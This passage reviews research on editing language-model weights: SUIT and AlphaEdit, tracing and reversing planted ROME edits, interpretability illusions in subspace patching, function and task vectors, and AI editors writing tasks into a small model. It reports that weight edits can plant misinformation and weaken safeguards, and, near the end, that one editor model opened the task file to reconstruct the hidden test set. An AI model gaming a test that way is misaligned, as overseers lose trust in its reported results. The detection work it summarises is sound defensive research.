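The columns of K are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of R are the desired changes in their values. K_p holds the keys from previous edits, and the identity matrix I keeps the update from growing too large. P is a projection that removes the directions used by a sample of existing knowledge. If P maps a key to zero, so does Δ, so the edit leaves that key's output unchanged.

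In the two-number example, suppose existing knowledge uses only the key (1, 0). P then sets the first number to zero, so the new key (1, 1) becomes (0, 1). The edit no longer affects (1, 0), whereas ROME gave it 20% of the change. This guarantee covers only keys that P removes completely, and a real model has many keys that the sample does not represent.

Park and colleagues argue that the choice of key and value also needs a constraint. The key for "Chrome", for example, contains features that distinguish it from other names, along with features common to many names. SUIT removes most of the common part. The researchers collect keys for 10,000 entities, use singular value decomposition to find their strongest shared directions, and subtract these from the key:

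```
k'  =  k − U·Uᵀ·k
```

U contains the shared directions as its columns. For the value, SUIT changes the residual stream h along only two directions of length one. Gradient descent finds w₁, which favours the new answer, and w₂, which favours the old one. The edit then exchanges their strengths:

```
h'  =  h + (h·w₂ − h·w₁)·w₁ + (h·w₁ − h·w₂)·w₂
```

Suppose the edit changes Chrome's developer from Google to Apple, and w₁ and w₂ are at right angles. If h has strength 1 along the Apple direction and 5 along the Google direction, the formula swaps the two strengths. Park and colleagues write the result into the weights with AlphaEdit's formula, using the restricted key and value.

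They tested preservation more strictly than Meng and colleagues had, by checking whether the model still gave its previous correct answer. These are the results for Llama 3 8B after 1,000 edits. The first, second and last columns of figures are for batches of 100:

| Method | New facts recalled | Neighbours preserved | Neighbours preserved, single edits | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.4 |
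| MEMIT | 76.2% | 28.2% | 0.0% | 60.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 31.0% | 16.5% | 62.2 |
| SUIT | 99.7% | 74.2% | 71.9% | 63.0 |

With AlphaEdit, the model lost more than two-thirds of the neighbouring facts, but its average score on six general benchmarks fell by only 1.2 points. General benchmarks can therefore miss serious damage to facts close to the edit. With SUIT, the model still lost about a quarter of the neighbouring facts.

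The shared directions seem to explain much of the difference. Park and colleagues used squared vector length to measure how much of each edit's effect on neighbouring prompts came through these directions, and found 81% for AlphaEdit, 68% for MEMIT and 2% for SUIT. But removing too many shared directions also weakens the intended edit.

The AlphaEdit figures come from SUIT's developers, who tuned their competing method's settings on CounterFact. Their results on another dataset, zsRE, are a better check. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3, the first four tokens of the model's answers to unrelated questions were unchanged in 39.8% of cases with SUIT and 18.3% with AlphaEdit. This measure counts harmless rewording as a change, but the results suggest that neither method affects only the chosen facts.

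### Planting false facts and detecting them

CounterFact consists of false statements, so ROME's success on it also shows that anyone who has a model's weights can plant misinformation in it. Published work shows that targeted edits can weaken trained safeguards too.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Rank-One Model Edits*, looked for traces of ROME in the weights of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. In the two GPT models, more than 80% of the rows in the added matrix pointed in the same direction. The edit therefore made the rows of the full matrix unusually similar, which revealed the edited layer. In Llama 3, the rows were split about evenly between two opposite directions, and this signal disappeared.

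They could also recover the new answer from an edited model's weights. They trained one layer of the original model to output that answer when they inserted the edited matrix, without showing it the edited prompt. This worked at least 97% of the time on relations seen in training, and almost as often on new ones. However, the method requires a copy of the original model, and anyone who has one can just restore the old weights.

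Their method for reversing an edit does not need the original weights. A ROME edit has to be strong to change the answer, so it tends to appear among the edited matrix's largest singular components. Youssef and colleagues deleted those components and checked whether the model returned to its original output:

| Model | Components deleted | Original output recovered | Planted answer remains |
|---|---|---|---|
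| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |

These are the best results for each model among deletions of up to 15 components, so they may be slightly optimistic. A defender would also need to know which matrix to repair, and the row test does not identify it for Llama 3. The experiments covered one ROME edit at a time. An attacker might make a change harder to detect by spreading it over several layers or keeping it out of the largest components.

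## When an edit works for the wrong reason

ROME can change a fact by editing a layer that causal tracing does not pick out, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where a model stores that fact. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports a similar problem with edits to internal representations. Intervening on a small subspace can produce the output a researcher predicted, but through a pathway the model does not normally use.

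They studied subspace patching, which copies part of an activation from one run into another. If h is the activation in the run being changed, h' the activation in the other run and v a direction of length one, the new activation is

```
h_new  =  h + (vᵀh' − vᵀh)·v
```

The patch replaces the component of h along v and leaves the rest of h unchanged. If the model's answer changes as expected, a researcher might conclude that the model represents the relevant feature along v.

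### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues use a tiny network to show why this conclusion can be wrong. The network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and combines them using the output weights (0, 2, 1). The output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x, so the network copies its input through the third unit.

Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in values from a run with input 5:

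| Direction patched | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the two runs differ by 4/√2 along the direction. The patch multiplies this difference by (1, 1, 0)/√2 and adds the result, (2, 2, 0), to (1, 0, 1). The output is then 2×2 + 1×1 = 5, the same as when the third unit is patched, even though the third unit still holds the old input. For any pair of inputs x and x', the patch sets the second unit to (x' − x)/2, and the output becomes x'.

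This direction combines two units. The first is causally disconnected: it differs between the runs but cannot affect the output. The second is dormant, so it could affect the output but has the same value on every normal input. Patching either one alone does nothing. Patching along their sum uses the difference in the disconnected unit to push the dormant unit to a value it never normally takes. A direction at angle α between the two units raises the output by 4·sin(2α), which reaches its maximum of 4 at an equal mix (α = 45°).

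### The same effect in GPT-2

An MLP in GPT-2 small has plenty of room for both ingredients of a misleading subspace. It computes 3,072 hidden values and multiplies them by a matrix that has only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space are disconnected from the output. The hidden values depend on the residual stream, so a signal in the stream leaves traces in them. The output matrix can also write in any direction, including that of the signal. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect a misleading subspace in most MLPs that sit between a part that writes a signal and a later part that reads it.

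On the indirect object task, GPT-2's layer 8 MLP lies between the inhibition heads, which write the name-position signal, and the mover heads, which read it, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from the MLP itself. Makelov and colleagues applied distributed alignment search, which finds a direction by gradient descent, to the MLP's hidden values. They trained the direction to make GPT-2 behave as if the two names had switched places, then tested it on new names, objects and places, and a new sentence template.

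Their main measure was the fractional logit difference decrease, or FLDD:

```
FLDD  =  1 − (logit difference after the patch) / (logit difference before)
```

The logit difference is the right name's lead over the repeated name, meaning how much higher its logit is, and it averages about 3.3 here. An FLDD of 0% means the lead is unchanged, 100% means it has disappeared, and above 100% means the model now tends to prefer the repeated name. A negative FLDD means the lead has grown. The researchers also measured interchange accuracy, the share of patches after which the model predicts the repeated name. The conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2024), by Makelov, Lange and colleagues, defines interchange accuracy slightly differently, as the share of prompts on which the patch reverses the order of the two names' scores.

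| What they patched | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden values of the layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Entire residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

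Patching the trained direction in the MLP removed almost half of the correct name's lead, yet replacing all of the MLP's hidden values made the lead slightly larger. Removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of the effect. Using 100 dimensions instead of one did not solve the problem. Patching them removed 62% of the lead, but patching the disconnected and connected parts separately removed only 17%.

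In another test, they trained a direction on the hidden values of an MLP with random weights, then added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This reduced the lead even more than the original direction had. Random weights contain nothing learned about names, so the effect must depend mainly on where the MLP sits in the model.

The evidence for the direction in the residual stream was much stronger. For this test, the researchers counted a part of the direction as disconnected if the three mover heads could not read it, and removing that part made little difference. The direction was also similar to one computed separately by averaging the gradient of the mover heads' attention to the two names. Their cosine was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Among the attention heads, only the inhibition heads wrote different amounts along the trained direction for the two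 word orders. Every earlier contribution at the last token also has to pass through the residual stream, so no signal can bypass a patch there.

### The link to rank-one edits

Makelov and colleagues found the effect in factual recall too. They took 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL could recall, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, they trained one direction in an MLP so that patching along it from one subject to the other would change the answer, for example from "Paris" to "Rome". These patches often succeeded, but they stopped changing the answer when the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction or replaced all of the MLP's hidden values.

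They then proved that every such patch has a matching rank-one weight edit. Let u_A and u_B be the MLP's hidden values for the two subjects, and W its output matrix:

```
patch:   output  →  W·u_A + a          with  a = (vᵀ(u_B − u_A)) · W·v
edit:    W  →  W + a·bᵀ                with  bᵀu_A = 1
```

For the input u_A, the edit adds a·(bᵀu_A) = a, the same vector as the patch. In the three-unit network, a is 4 and u_A is (1, 0, 1). Choosing b = (1, 0, 0) changes the output weights from (0, 2, 1) to (4, 2, 1), and an input of 1 now gives 5. The edit leaves the third weight unchanged and makes the network use a unit that previously had no effect on the output. Unlike the patch, it also affects every other input, so an input of 2 now gives 10. ROME chooses b to limit these effects on other inputs. In GPT-2 XL, the patches and their matching edits changed the facts about equally well.

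In layers 20 to 35, ROME edits closely resembled, but did not exactly match, an intervention along a single direction. When Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention's success score fell below 0.001, where 1 means the model is certain of the new answer.

This could explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing had not located them. An edit needs a layer whose hidden values identify the subject and whose output matrix can be changed to write the new answer. That layer need not have supplied the old answer. Makelov and colleagues don't consider a dormant pathway a defect in an edit, because an edit is supposed to change the model.

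### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They had developed distributed alignment search and regard these directions as genuine discoveries about how a model represents information. Geiger also co-wrote the conference version of Makelov et al.'s paper.

Their main argument is that the true direction in the three-unit network fails the same test. The third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). The disconnected part contributes 2×(−0.4) + 0.8 = 0 to the output. Patching with the connected part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect.

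That figure depends on leaving the connected part at its shortened length of 0.45, which weakens the patch both when it reads the difference and when it writes it. Rescaling the connected part to length one gives the hidden values (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output 5, so the true direction passes. Wu and colleagues claim in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but the arithmetic shows that it makes the loss smaller.

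Even with rescaling, the test does not distinguish the misleading direction from the true one in this network, because both pass. The network has a single output, so the connected part of any direction lies along (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6 and so looks better than the true one. The test can be informative only when the output has many dimensions, as an MLP's does.

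The example also depends on the choice of coordinates, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge. Rotating the hidden space can make (1, 1, 0)/√2 a single unit. This unit holds x/√2 and has an output weight of √2, so it seems to carry the signal. In a transformer, a similar rotation would have to mix an MLP's hidden values with the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues reject such a rotation because heads and MLPs seem to do different jobs. That is a reasonable way to choose between explanations, but it does not prove that only one of them is true.

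Wu and colleagues also argue that an interchange accuracy of 4.2% shows a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that FLDD can be large when the model's output has barely changed. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the FLDD is about 50%. But GPT-2 starts with a much stronger preference. Its average logit lead of 3.3 corresponds to odds of about 27 to 1, which the MLP patch reduces to about 6 to 1. Four heads write the position signal, so a change at one place may matter without reversing the answer. Still, a researcher who checked interchange accuracy would be unlikely to mistake this direction for the main position signal. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so the two groups largely agree on the measurements.

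The criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger because each direction was trained on a single pair of facts. It only had to produce one known answer and might not work on any other fact. The experiment shows that a dormant pathway can force an answer in many layers, but not that a search trained and tested on many facts would be equally misleading.

The reply does not undermine the −8% result or the random-weights test, because neither depends on splitting a direction into parts. The one other explanation left is that the MLP contains two position signals that normally cancel out, and the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues cannot rule this out for a particular layer, but they think it is unlikely that every MLP between two communicating heads contains such a pair.

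### How the inhibition channel compares

Merullo and colleagues applied the same two measures to their inhibition components, using pairs of prompts that differed only in the order of the names. Patching the components gave an FLDD of 97.5% and an interchange accuracy of 35%. The baseline scored −8% and 0%, and a direction used for comparison scored 111.5% and 45.1%. They concluded that these subspaces are a primary mechanism for choosing the name.

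The comparison is less favourable to the inhibition components than it looks. The baseline comes from replacing all the hidden values of the layer 8 MLP, which has little role in the task, so almost any real position signal would beat it. The 111.5% direction is the average gradient of the mover heads' attention, although Merullo and colleagues describe it as directly optimised. The direction that Makelov and colleagues trained on the model's output reached 140.7% and 74.8%, reversing more than twice as many answers as the inhibition components did.

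The rest of the study provides better evidence. Merullo and colleagues chose the components by their composition scores, not by training them to change the output, so they were less likely to select a dormant pathway. The signal also varies with word order in ordinary runs, and deleting a component usually weakens inhibition, neither of which would happen if the direction were dormant.

The evidence for the gain on the list task is weaker. Merullo and colleagues report FLDD and interchange accuracy only for the name task, and in their sweep on lists they ignored what the heads would normally have output. Some of the successful settings may therefore be ones GPT-2 never produces by itself.

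### Newer tests for hidden pathways

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) suggests that a wide range of intervention methods often push a model's activations outside their normal range. Some of these departures are harmless, for instance when later layers don't use the unusual part of the activation. Others activate hidden pathways, which can produce the expected answer in one situation while changing the model's behaviour in others.

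*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu, 2026) tested how often a search would exploit such pathways by planting them in pretrained language models. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models' normal behaviour did not change. When Liu ran distributed alignment search on a gender task with one type of planted pathway present, the pathways supplied most of the effect in 81–100% of the successful interventions. The search often succeeded even when Liu excluded the subspace that the model actually used. The experiment shows that optimisation finds hidden pathways when they exist, but it did not measure how common they are in unmodified models.

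Liu also proposes a test that does not require knowing where the pathways are. It holds later units to the values seen in normal runs with the same output, then measures how much of the intervention's effect disappears. A similar check on the three-unit network would keep the second unit at 0. The misleading patch would then give unit values of (3, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while a patch to the third unit would still give an output of 5.

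Checking only the size of a patch would miss the problem, because a patch along one direction is never longer than the full difference between the two runs (*Whose Effect Is It?*, 2026). In the three-unit network, the misleading patch has length 2.8 and the full difference has length 5.7. *Whose Effect Is It?* instead compares the effect of patching a trained direction with the effect of replacing the whole activation at the same place. By this comparison, even the well-supported direction in GPT-2's residual stream has an inflated effect, since its FLDD was 140.7%, against 123.6% for the entire stream. The measured effect of a real direction can therefore overstate its normal role.

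Researchers can also reduce the risk by choosing subspaces by a criterion other than their effect on the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces that vary as independently of each other as possible. It patches them only in the residual stream and examines what they represent. Because the method does not optimize for changing the answer, it would be unlikely to put a disconnected direction and a dormant one in the same subspace by accident.

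### Why the pathway matters on new inputs

A researcher needs evidence from ordinary runs, as well as a changed output, to show that an edit acts on the model's own mechanism. When the relevant part of the input changes, the model's activations should change along the edited direction, and the heads or MLPs named in the explanation should be the ones that write and read this signal. Removing the signal should weaken the behaviour, although backup heads can partly compensate. The edit should also keep working when activations in later parts of the model stay within their normal range.

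The three-unit network shows what could go wrong without this evidence. Suppose the first unit stops copying x on a new kind of input, so that the hidden values become (0, 0, x). The original network still works, and so does a patch to the third unit. But the patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 now does nothing, because the first two units no longer differ between runs. A weight edit could do more harm. With the edited weights (4, 2, 1), the hidden values (−2, 0, 1) would give −7, whereas the original weights would give 1. The first unit never affected the original network's output, so training did nothing to keep it stable.

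Held-out problems may not reveal this weakness if they resemble the original ones. For example, the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP still worked on new names and a new sentence template. An edit that uses an unusual pathway can still be useful, as many ROME edits are, if it passes broad enough tests. But those tests are then the only evidence that it will work on other inputs, because an explanation of the model's normal mechanism doesn't apply to it.

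## Word-pair tasks: adding a task vector or writing the task into the weights

ROME and its successors change what a model answers about one subject. Other edits aim to add a whole task, such as giving the opposite of any word. Most language models can already do this if the prompt contains a few solved examples:

```
rare → common, late → early, teach →
```

A good continuation is "learn". The prompt "teach →" alone doesn't show which task the user wants, so the model has to infer it from the examples. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the examples change the model's behaviour while its weights stay the same. In 2023 two groups found that a single vector can replace the examples. They found this independently, according to *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025). In November 2026 a third group had GPT-6 Astra and other models write such vectors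 into a small model's weights.

### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) first tried averaging GPT-J's residual stream at the last token of many antonym prompts, then adding that average to the residual stream as the model processed a single new word. The best result they report for this method was at layer 12, where GPT-J gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time.

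To get a better vector, they looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed a consistent task, then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts:

```
effect(head)  =  P(answer | shuffled examples, output replaced)
                 −  P(answer | shuffled examples)
```

Averaging this effect over many tasks, they picked the ten strongest of GPT-J's 448 heads. These heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples. The function vector for a task is the sum of their average outputs on prompts for that task:

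```
v_task  =  sum over chosen heads of average output
x       →  x + v_task
```

The researchers add the vector at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. They tested it on antonyms, capitals, French translations, past tenses, plurals and capitalisation:

| Model | No examples | With vector | Shuffled examples | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
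| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These percentages cover only the words that the model got right when it had ten examples, so 57.5% is the share of an existing ability that the vector recovered. On the same six tasks without examples, the simple average reached only 9.5% in GPT-J. On 34 other tasks, function vectors reached 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2.

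The same vector works for every word, so it can't contain the answers. It also has little effect when added in the late layers, which suggests that it starts a computation that later layers have to finish.

Function vectors also worked with other wordings, though less well. Across 20 other prompt templates, GPT-J averaged 40.0% accuracy with the vectors and 6.2% without. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. With the vector added, GPT-J completed "The word x can be understood as a synonym for" with the antonym of x 52.7% of the time, even though a synonym would be correct.

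Adding a task vector doesn't require knowing the answer, unlike the repairs to lists and coloured objects. But someone has to choose the task, and the vector pushes the model towards that task on any prompt, even when the task doesn't suit the prompt.

The other 2023 study, *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023), replaced the model's vector instead of adding to it. The researchers ran a model on solved examples followed by a dummy word, saved the residual stream at the final arrow, and inserted it at the arrow in a prompt containing only a new word. Across 18 tasks, the seven models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples. When the researchers gave a model examples of past tenses but inserted the vector for "-ing" forms, it produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

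How models form these vectors is still uncertain. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt.

### The test on 36 models

Both studies covered only a few model families. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tried function vectors on 36 models from 14 families, with about 1.5 to 70 billion weights each. They tried task vectors on 29 of these, and a third method, DoLa, on ten models.

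For the two kinds of vector, they used 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translations to and from English. They compared each model's accuracy with the vector to its accuracy with five examples. The table shows how many combinations of model and task exceeded half, 90% or all of the five-example accuracy:

| Method | Half | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
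| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

Da Silva and colleagues do not count how many models each vector helped or harmed, and success often varied between tasks within one model. Their figures are also optimistic because they searched over layers and other settings and kept the best score. Even so, with a function vector, about a quarter of the combinations never exceeded half of the five-example accuracy.

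DoLa adjusts the probability of each next word by comparing the last layer's prediction with an earlier layer's. It is meant to favour factual knowledge, which is assumed to emerge in the later layers. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, DoLa raised the accuracy of two models, left five unchanged and lowered three. (The appendix gives different starting scores for some models, which would turn Qwen 2 7B's loss into a gain and Llama 3 70B's result into a loss.) On FACTOR, a second test of factual accuracy, three models improved, four stayed the same and three got worse. Only the first version of Llama, the family in DoLa's original study, gained more than one point.

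Part of DoLa's original gain came from a scoring error. The original evaluation added up positive scores for each word, which favoured long answers, and on some questions the right answer was the longest. Under that scoring, DoLa raised Llama 7B from 0.41 to 0.62 on one TruthfulQA measure. Da Silva and colleagues got the same 0.62 without DoLa by adding a constant to every word's score. With correct scoring, DoLa reached 0.52.

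They attribute the failures to assumptions behind all three methods that don't hold in every model. Function vectors rely on a few heads carrying the task. In GPT-J, two heads were nearly enough for naming capitals, but in Mistral 7B v0.3 the vector had no effect until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. DoLa relies on the right answer emerging gradually. In most of the models, right and wrong answers gained probability at the same layer, so comparing with earlier layers gave little useful information.

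Da Silva and colleagues could not determine why models differ. They found no clear pattern in architecture, and checkpoints of one model, OLMo, did not support their idea that a second stage of pretraining was responsible. Size alone does not explain the failures either, since all seven models with at least 13 billion weights responded reasonably well to task vectors. The results show that these methods need to be tested on each new model before they are used there, but not that the original findings about GPT-J were wrong.

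### Writing the task into the weights

In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) tested whether a language model could permanently write a task into another model's weights. In weight-space programming, a language model inspects and rewrites a network's weights by reasoning, without gradient training. The models doing the editing were GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, and most edits were to Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 494 million weights.

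The six tasks were antonyms, capitals, past tenses, English to French, doubling a number and adding 7 to it. Each test prompt had this form:

```
Input: rare
Output:
```

Without examples, the small model usually copied the input and got almost every answer wrong. For each task, the editor received 16 solved pairs and the exact format of the test. It could change any weight and run the small model up to 50 times in a Python session that rejected code that calculated gradients. The instructions did not mention in-context learning or task vectors, but the editors used the term "task vector" or "function vector" in 95 of 138 runs.

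In most runs, the editor measured how examples shift the residual stream at the last token, then wrote that shift into an MLP. The simplest version of the edit takes over one nearly inactive unit. In Qwen2.5, a unit has two rows of input weights, called gate and up, and a column of output weights:

```
gate row  =  up row  =  α·k
output column        =  v / (α·silu(α))

unit adds  silu(α·k·x) · (α·k·x) · v / (α·silu(α))
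```

Here v is the measured shift, α is a scale, and silu(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The editor chooses the direction k so that k·x is about 1 at the end of an "Input: … Output:" prompt and about 0 elsewhere. When k·x is 1, the fraction equals 1 and the unit adds exactly v. With α = 5 and k·x = 0.1, it adds only 0.6% of v. The edit therefore works as a task vector that is added mainly at the end of prompts in this format.

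Of 87 completed edits to this model, 32 used units of this kind. Another 17 changed one MLP's output matrix and left the existing switches unchanged. Astra wrote 12 of those 17. The remaining 38 changed word embeddings (the vectors the model looks up for its input tokens) or other matrices.

Some of the embedding edits made the test prompt look like a different prompt. To make the small model answer with capital cities, Gemini copied the embeddings of "Country" and "Capital" over those of "Input" and "Output". The small model then processed "Input: France, Output:" much as if it were "Country: France, Capital:". This edit gives the model a wording it already handles correctly, without adding any knowledge of geography.

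Skianis and Likas also tested whether the part of an edit they could interpret was responsible for its effect. They applied that part alone in 47 edits, and in 37 it kept at least 90% of the accuracy. In five of the other ten, the edit contained a recognisable unit, but the remaining changes produced the result. A readable mechanism in the weights may therefore contribute little to an edit's success.

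### Accuracy with examples, fine-tuning and edits

The table shows accuracy on test words that the editor had not seen, averaged over three random splits of the data:

| Method | Antonym | Capital | Past tense | French | n+7 | 2n | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 examples in the prompt | 93.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 86.8% | 83.9% | 80.6% | 89.3% |
| Astra's edit | 87.7% | 93.6% | 90.1% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 92.6% |
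| Astra's edit, no extra data | 85.4% | 89.2% | 90.6% | 76.2% | 55.1% | 89.7% | 81.0% |
| LoRA | 90.0% | 88.0% | 93.3% | 75.2% | 81.7% | 99.1% | 87.9% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 90.5% | 88.6% | 93.5% | 79.3% | 67.4% | 99.8% | 86.5% |

Astra's higher average comes entirely from arithmetic. On all four language tasks, the model edited with Astra was less accurate than the unedited model given 16 examples. Astra's lead over fine-tuning was not statistically significant after Skianis and Likas corrected for multiple comparisons.

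The arithmetic scores depended partly on extra data. For n+7, Astra had generated every input from 0 to 999 and computed the answers in code. When the researchers limited it to the 16 given pairs, as the fine-tuned models were, its accuracy on n+7 fell from 100% to 55.1%, and its average fell below that of both kinds of fine-tuning. The claim in the paper's title therefore holds for Astra only when it can add its own knowledge of the task.

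Astra finished all 18 of its standard runs for about $1 each. Some editors were less reliable. Opus 5.5 left four of its 18 runs unfinished, and counting those runs lowers its average from 90.4% to 80.5%. Astra's method also worked on a newer small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base, where its edits averaged 91.0%, compared with 95.6% for 16 examples.

### The cost on ordinary text

Skianis and Likas measured damage to general language ability with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 17 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens. On Wikipedia text, the model scored 17.3 before editing, an average of 17.5 after Astra's edits and an average of 18.5 after LoRA.

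The switch is important for limiting the rise in perplexity. When the researchers used a script to add a task vector without a switch, perplexity rose to 47.1, but with one it stayed at 17.35. Larger edits were also riskier. None of the 44 edits that changed fewer than 100,000 weights raised perplexity by more than 5%, but five of the 14 that changed more than 10 million did.

Perplexity does not always reveal damage to other tasks that use the same prompt format. After Astra's edits, the model's accuracy on the other five tasks, with 16 examples in the prompt, fell by an average of 7.3 points. This is partly because the switches detected the prompt format much better than the specific task. Their median activation was 6.1 on the task for which the editor wrote them, 4.0 on the other five tasks and 0.00 on ordinary text.

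Combining two edits made this problem worse. When Gemini added the capitals task to a model that already contained its antonym edit, accuracy on antonyms fell from 90.5% to 0%. The weights of the first edit had not changed, but the model now processed every word as the name of a country. When a later version of the instructions included the earlier task and its examples, Gemini found the conflict, adjusted the old switches and kept antonym accuracy at 90.0%. Each result comes from a single run.

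### One wording or four

All of the accuracy figures so far use the "Input: … Output:" prompt that the editors knew about in advance. Skianis and Likas also tested Astra's edits with three other wordings. They then repeated the experiment with one change to the instructions, telling Astra that its score would be the average over all four:

| Wording of the test prompt | 16 examples | Astra told one wording | Astra told all four |
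|---|---|---|---|
| Input: x / Output: | 89.3% | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| Q: x / A: | 88.6% | 12.8% | 84.7% |
| x → | 86.0% | 4.7% | 59.0% |
| word: x / answer: | 87.7% | 19.0% | 84.3% |
| Mean | 87.9% | 32.3% | 77.9% |

In the first experiment, a model that could translate a new word into French when it followed "Input" usually failed when the same word followed "Q". Testing on held-out words had not revealed this weakness because every test prompt used the wording Astra knew.

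A switch that activates on only one format would produce this result, and the scripted edits provide some evidence that it contributes. Average accuracy fell from 59.2% on the original wording to 26.7% on the "Q" and "A" wording for edits with a switch, compared with a fall from 56.2% to 42.2% for edits without one. Astra's embedding edits would fail simply because the other prompts do not contain the words "Input" and "Output". Function vectors have neither limitation, since outside code adds them whatever the prompt is, but they also have no mechanism for staying inactive when the task doesn't apply.

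The second experiment shows that much of the narrowness came from the goal given to Astra. With the same 16 pairs and the same limit on running the model, Astra's edits worked far better on the other wordings once those counted towards its score. But accuracy on the original wording fell by 8.8 points, the typical edit grew from about 546,000 changed weights to 8.7 million, and average perplexity rose to 19.9.

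Telling Astra about four wordings still did not make the edits generalize to others. The researchers had chosen five more wordings before seeing any results, including "Question: x / Answer:" and "The input is x. The output is". The edits averaged only 20.9% on these. The fine-tuned models, trained on a single wording, scored between 17.1% and 29.8%, so this weakness is not specific to edits by a language model. The unedited model reached 79.9% when given 16 examples in each new wording, although those examples also showed it the required format.

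### Installing an ability and fitting a test

The small model could already do all six tasks when given examples, and most of Astra's edits for the language tasks connected a particular prompt format to that existing ability. A model with antonyms installed as a general ability would also respond to "Question: rare / Answer:", and a user could ask for an opposite without knowing which format the editor had seen. Scores on the original format cannot show whether an edit installed a general ability or only connected that format to an existing one.

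An edit that replaces a prompt can still be useful. Skianis and Likas gave Astra and Gemini 16 worked solutions to school mathematics problems and asked them to improve Qwen2.5-1.5B on such problems. The resulting edit raised its accuracy from 40.8% to 59.1%. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt instead raised it by almost exactly as much. Combining the two gave no further gain, which suggests that the edit mainly triggered the same reasoning as the phrase.

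Some edits did raise accuracy beyond what examples in the prompt could achieve. To make a 7-billion-weight Qwen model count the letters in a word, Gemini calculated the length of every token in the vocabulary, wrote the lengths into the embeddings, and used an attention head to add them up. The edited model was right on every test word. The unedited model was right on 85.7% when given 16 examples, and LoRA reached 52.8%. Gemini had written a rule into the model, but it changed about 7 billion weights to do so. When it tried the same task on a 14-billion-weight model, accuracy reached only 16.2%.

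Showing the editor the test inputs can also keep it from writing a general solution. In another experiment, Gemini received a description of each task and the test inputs, but no answers. It worked out the answers itself and scored 100% on those inputs in all six tasks. On 30 other inputs per task, the arithmetic edits still scored 100%, but the antonym edit scored 6.7%, the capitals edit 16.7% and the translation edit 0%, because Gemini had stored the answers one by one. When it received only 16 training inputs, again without answers, the edits it completed averaged 94% on unseen test words.

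In an additional experiment with open-weight models, one editor, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, opened the file that defined the tasks, reconstructed the hidden test set and used it to check its antonym edit. Skianis and Likas discarded the run and blocked access to such files in the eleven runs that followed.

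## GPT-6 Astra's repair of a small model that loops

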